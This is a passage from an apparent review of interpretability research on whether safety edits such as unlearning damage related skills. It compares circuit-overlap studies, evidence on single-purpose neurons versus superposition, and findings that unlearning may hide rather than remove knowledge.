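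The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Kisako and colleagues compared the connections between components, while Li and Subramani compared the components themselves. Two tasks can use the same MLP block through different connections. The measured overlap also depends on the method used to estimate contributions. In Li and Subramani's tests, two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced an average overlap of 0.56.

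Studies of attention heads fall between these results. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that similar tasks share many heads, while unrelated tasks often use different ones. It also reports that a head used for two tasks may produce a different output for each. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports limited overlap among the most important heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks.

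*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) finds that, in a model that takes images, some of the same attention heads recur across related spatial relations. One of them attends to the relevant parts of the picture in various questions about what is "on top of" what. Damage to such a head could impair several spatial questions at once, whatever objects they involved. But these experiments, like the others on circuits, use models without a safety edit, so they identify routes by which damage could spread without testing whether unlearning or refusal training actually harms a shared circuit.

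### Neurons with one main job

The best-known evidence for superposition was a neuron in an early image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons mixed unrelated concepts like this, edits would unpredictably damage abilities far removed from their target, possibly including structural skills. Several studies from late 2026 suggest that such mixing is less common than researchers had thought.

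In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the early examples, one of which Cammarata had helped discover. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many neurons that look mixed started by detecting one thing and then expanded to related things. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

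Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It finds that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single role or one dominant role, but that some have several. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations examined raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

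That last result is compatible with large models using many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The study didn't measure how many jobs each neuron has, so it doesn't test the 90 percent figure, but it suggests that any two tasks in a large model have many opportunities to share neurons.

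In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than only what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Removing the neuron to suppress the first fact could weaken the second, even though the two share only a word, as do facts about the shuttle Challenger and the Challenger Deep.

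Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. Removing a fact this way would therefore tend to harm related knowledge first. Together, these findings weaken superposition as an explanation for damage to unrelated skills and strengthen the case that edits damage related concepts.

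Single-purpose neurons don't rule out superposition, because a model's neurons all write to a shared vector. The models that Li and Subramani tested have at least 229,376 neurons each, but that vector has only a few thousand dimensions, so the neurons' output directions must overlap even if every neuron has only one function. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two ideas as the same. The distinction matters for edits because ROME and UCE change a weight matrix along directions in its input, and those directions can involve many neurons. Single-purpose neurons would help mainly with edits that act on one neuron at a time.

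In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. If the knowledge is only hidden, the collateral damage would depend on what triggers the suppression as well as on which neurons store the knowledge. RMU's failures on text containing "Challenger" with a capital C are consistent with this.

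The neuron studies cover language models and image classifiers, but the clearest losses in binding and position come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Nobody has shown that neurons in an image generator are divided as neatly by function, or that some are dedicated to counting and binding. In language models, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement, so at least one grammatical skill has a small set of neurons that a developer could try to protect during an edit.
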